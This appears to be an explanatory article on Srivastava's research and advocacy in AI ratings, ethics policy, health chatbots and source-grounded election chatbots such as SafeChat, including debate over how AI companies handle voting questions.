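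Once trained, the planner took about 0.14 milliseconds per decision in the 30-stage task, compared with 16.57 for the heuristic. That difference would matter if a system had to choose its models again for every request. A developer who assembles the system once would wait about half a second for the heuristic to make all 30 choices, and would not have to train a planner.

### Use outside the research group

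Anyone can use the causal method through ARC (AI Rating through Causality), a web tool that covers sentiment analysis, forecasting, classification into two categories and recommendations for groups. In *Rating AI Models for Robustness Through a Causal Lens* (2025), Lakkaraju hoped that ARC would encourage platforms such as Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, to adopt better measures of robustness. He also wrote that the group had not yet found a formal relationship between the scores of individual models and the score of the system they form.

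Researchers at the bank J.P. Morgan co-wrote both the forecasting paper and the planning paper. Their involvement shows interest from the financial industry, but it isn't evidence that the bank uses the ratings to choose its models.

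## What has Srivastava done and argued for in AI ethics and safety?

Alongside the research on ratings, Srivastava has helped several organisations write guidance for people who build, use or regulate AI.

### Work with policy and standards bodies

In 2018 and 2019, Srivastava represented IBM in the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, universities and campaign groups. He belonged to its working group on fair, transparent and accountable AI, and contributed to an April 2019 report on minimum requirements for deploying AI responsibly.

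The World Economic Forum started a project on health chatbots in January 2020, shortly before the pandemic made them common. Its *Chatbots RESET* framework (2020) contains 10 principles, including safety and data protection, and 75 recommended actions for developers, healthcare providers and regulators. It also grades chatbots by their level of automation. At the lowest level, a chatbot collects information and a person makes the decisions. At the highest, it handles the whole diagnosis and treatment plan, and a person steps in only to approve it if needed. Srivastava was one of 22 people the two lead authors thanked for their contributions. Four pilot projects then used the framework, including one by the Apollo hospital group in India.

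In the same period he mentored the development of a data protection handbook for AI developers in India. The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, produced it with the German development agency GIZ and two Indian partners. His author profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, lists his Leshner public-engagement fellowship, which focused on AI and also ran from 2020 to 2021.

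In February 2024, Srivastava became the University of South Carolina's lead in the AI Safety Institute Consortium, according to AI4Society. NIST, the US standards agency, brought together more than 280 organisations in the consortium to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI.

In June 2025, the US commerce secretary re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST. In May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a broader focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI. Some safety work continues, with one of the six task groups drafting standards for testing AI and NIST restarting another on chemical and biological security.

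Existing members keep their place if they sign an amended agreement. In its *AI Consortium FAQs* from July 2026, NIST said it expected activities to resume in earnest that August. Members can describe their role publicly only in wording that NIST supplies. NIST also says it doesn't evaluate or endorse commercial products through the consortium, so the consortium is not the independent rating agency that Srivastava and Rossi proposed in 2018. Its nearest equivalent is a task group that writes standard templates for documenting models and datasets.

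### Ethics papers, teaching and research gifts

Srivastava and Rossi presented their first paper on bias ratings at the 2018 AI, Ethics, and Society conference. In 2022 they and four co-authors presented a paper there on making human-like moral decisions. In 2021 Srivastava and three colleagues introduced an issue of the magazine *IEEE Internet Computing* on sociotechnical approaches to AI ethics and accountability, which study an AI system together with the people and organisations around it.

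He first taught a graduate course on trusted AI in autumn 2021, and it became a regular course in 2023. Students learn about fairness, explanation, software testing and where data come from. He has also taught the rating methods to other researchers, in a 2021 tutorial with Rossi at a major AI conference and a 2024 tutorial at a conference on AI in finance.

Cisco and JPMorgan Chase paid for part of the rating research. AI4Society's *Funding* lists gifts of $80,000 from Cisco for 2022–23 and $70,000 from JPMorgan Chase for 2023–24. JPMorgan Chase's gift was for generating "trust certificates" for black-box AI systems in finance.

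Srivastava and Rossi's proposal depends on a rater that is independent of the companies it rates. Cisco and JPMorgan both have a commercial interest in AI and could gain from a lenient standard, so the group would have a conflict of interest if it rated its donors' systems. Developing a method is different from issuing ratings, though, and the gifts don't show that the companies influenced any results. An agency that adopted the method would need other funding, or would at least have to disclose such gifts and let outsiders repeat its tests.

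### Chatbots during COVID-19

In *Did Chatbots Miss Their 'Apollo Moment'?* (2021), Srivastava argued that chatbots had missed their best chance to be useful. During the pandemic, millions of people had to decide whether to seek care, stay at home or claim benefits. He thought existing technology could have given them reliable advice suited to their own circumstances, but most chatbots only answered simple questions.

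Some of his evidence comes from before the pandemic. In a 2018 study by Bickmore and colleagues, 54 people asked voice assistants from Amazon, Apple and Google for medical help. They completed only 168 of 394 tasks. In 49 of the completed tasks, the action they reported could have caused harm, and in 27 of those it could have caused death. In a 2020 study, commercial assistants responded appropriately to only 41 per cent of prompts about safety-critical matters such as violence and mental health.

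By June 2020, three-quarters of US states were developing chatbots to answer questions about COVID-19 and unemployment benefits. A journalist who described the same condition to eight chatbots got answers ranging from "low" risk to advice to isolate at home. Srivastava blamed such differences on insufficient testing of the chatbots. He also pointed out that most of them assumed users could read English and use a smartphone, and that many offered nothing a website or phone line didn't.

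He therefore advised developers to build a chatbot only where a conversation helps. Someone looking for the nearest hospital can type a postcode into a web page and get the answer in one step, while a person with a sensitive problem, such as depression, may benefit more from a conversation. He also wanted better testing methods, tools that generate versions of a chatbot in several languages, and independent trust ratings.

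One objection is that simple answers were what many people needed. The University of Georgia's *Paging Nurse Chatbot* describes chatbots that handled thousands of basic questions when callers were overwhelming doctors' offices and health agencies. Many governments, employers and healthcare providers also adopted IBM's assistant, according to *Leveraging conversational technology to answer common COVID-19 questions*. But that study, which IBM Watson Health funded, didn't measure whether users got their questions answered. Srivastava accepts that the basic information was valuable but objects to the lack of personal advice, and adoption figures don't show whether chatbots gave any.

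His claim that existing technology could have done much better is harder to defend. The voice assistants he cites as evidence failed at most medical tasks, and he reports a growing consensus that chatbots that could solve problems with users needed more research. Developers may have been right to stick to simple questions in 2020, because a chatbot that gave personal medical advice could have done more harm.

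### Official information for voters

Srivastava came to see elections as a second chance that AI developers were about to miss. He helped organise three workshops on the subject between 2021 and 2024 and co-edited a book, *PROMISE* (2025). In *A Vision for Reinventing Credible Elections with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he set a goal of raising voter participation by at least 5 per cent. He thought current methods could achieve 1 to 2 per cent.

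He reasons that some people don't vote because they can't easily find out how, when or where. An index of the effort needed to vote ranks South Carolina 43rd and Mississippi 49th among US states. In 2022, South Carolina's official list of frequently asked questions had 30 answers and Mississippi's had only 12, averaging about 120 words each. After a later study of all 50 states, his group recommended that states answer at least 50 questions, in simple language.

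The plan is to collect official answers, distribute them, and make them easier to understand. Srivastava prefers official sources because the law requires election officials to give accurate information and people can hold them to account in court. In *Promoting AI's Safe Usage for Elections*, slides for a talk to election security specialists, Srivastava (2026) adds what he calls an extreme analogy with punishment, which is justice when the state carries it out but a crime when a private person does.

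A legal duty doesn't ensure that information is complete, as Mississippi's 12 answers show. Voters who distrust the officials have little reason to trust a chatbot that repeats the officials' information. Srivastava would let users add other sources, such as the non-profit League of Women Voters, and have the chatbot show where each answer came from. He acknowledges that mixing sources could make some voters trust the chatbot less.

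To distribute official information, he proposes "infobots", programs that share it on social networks and counter false claims. Planning methods would help election officials decide where and when to use them. This is the riskiest part of the proposal, because an official who favoured one party could use the same tools to influence opinion. Nature Asia (2025) describes experiments suggesting that conversations with AI can sway people's political views, although the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Srivastava wants the work to be apolitical, but that would depend on who controls the infobots.

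### A chatbot that can decline to answer

To make official answers easier to understand, his group developed SafeChat, a method for building chatbots that answer only from approved sources. The paper expresses the restriction as:

sᵢ ∈ A ∪ A_DNA

Here sᵢ is the chatbot's response at turn i of the conversation, A is the set of approved answers, and A_DNA is a set of "do not answer" responses. Every response must come from one of the two sets. If a voter asks how to register after moving, the chatbot looks for the approved answer on changes of address. It can shorten a long answer by selecting sentences from it. If the voter asks which candidate is best, the chatbot can decline to answer.

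A language model can help the chatbot recognise different ways of asking the same question, but it doesn't write the answer. This prevents the chatbot from inventing voting rules, though it can still give the wrong approved answer. For example, someone who asks about voting by post from abroad might get the rules for people living in the state.

In 2023, the group described prototypes for South Carolina and Mississippi after an initial focus-group evaluation. It released ElectionBot-SC for the 2024 election, and AI4Society's *Elections 2024* invited people to join a randomised trial. The 2025 paper has no results on turnout, and Srivastava presents the link between better information and higher participation as a hypothesis.

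Other researchers have found some support for it. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. People who used the chatbot rated its information as trustworthy and reported a stronger intention to vote. But people often say they will vote and then don't, so this is only weak evidence for a 5 per cent rise in turnout.

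### Language models and elections

Srivastava argues that relying only on chatbots based on large language models is unsafe in elections. His own evidence comes from personal finance. In *Can LLMs be Good Financial Advisors?* (2023), Lakkaraju, Vuruma and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard 13 questions about bank accounts, credit cards and certificates of deposit. Srivastava cites the group's finance research as showing that such chatbots can't reliably keep to a list of approved answers. The models tested are now several generations old. He also wrote that these chatbots don't show their sources. Many now do when they search the web, though a cited source may not support the answer.

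Burke (2024), in *'The chatbots are not ready for primetime'*, reported that popular chatbots were giving US voters false and misleading information in early 2024. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) summarises tests in which the Dutch data protection authority had chatbots match voters with parties. The top match was one of two parties, PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, in more than 56 per cent of cases, and in over 80 per cent for one chatbot.

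However, the British government's AI Security Institute found that people who used chatbots to look up political issues learned about as much as people who used search engines. The Dutch tests involved advice on how to vote, which may be a harder task than explaining an issue. Erikson (2026) reports in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* that before the UK's local elections in May 2026, nearly 5 per cent of voters had already used a chatbot to decide how to vote.

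AI companies have sometimes avoided election questions. In January 2024, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send users who asked certain questions about voting procedures to an authoritative website. In the online discussion *ChatGPT and policies during elections*, Srivastava (2024) complained that the leading chatbot company would "punt questions to a manually created FAQ". Swapneel Mehta, another member of the group, replied that this might be the most responsible policy until companies could prevent false answers, because a mistake about voting could do so much damage.

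Srivastava answered that nobody was objecting to OpenAI's approach, but that mistakes also cause harm in health, finance and energy. If developers avoid every such field, he argued, chatbots will never solve problems that matter, so researchers should work out what an ideal system would do. Mehta thought the harm depended on the use. A wrong helpline number from a bank does less harm than a wrong test result from a hospital.

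In his 2026 talk, Srivastava still described AI companies as "missing in action" on elections, despite his reply to Mehta. Yet SafeChat is also cautious, relying on official answers and declining some questions. The main difference is that SafeChat gives voters the official answer within the conversation, in a form they may find easier to understand, so they don't have to look for it on another site.

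### Regulation and long-term risk

Srivastava's most specific comments on regulation are in the 2021 COVID-19 survey. He wrote that liability rules are well understood for medical devices but unclear for chatbots. He wanted developers to classify health chatbots by how critical their use is, then test and market them accordingly. A chatbot that gives a clinic's opening hours would need much less testing than one that decides who needs urgent care.

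His 2026 slides list further reading on AI laws in the United States, the European Union, China and Africa, without endorsing any of them. In the same talk, he called for stronger safeguards against AI's risks and for publishing the results of AI evaluations as official data.

In the survey, the elections paper and the talk, he mostly discusses the risks of wrong answers, bias, loss of privacy and misinformation. In the talk he attributes fake news and similar harms to "human intentions on AI steroids". He takes no position in these works on severe or long-term risks, such as people losing control of advanced AI systems, which is not evidence that he thinks such risks are small.
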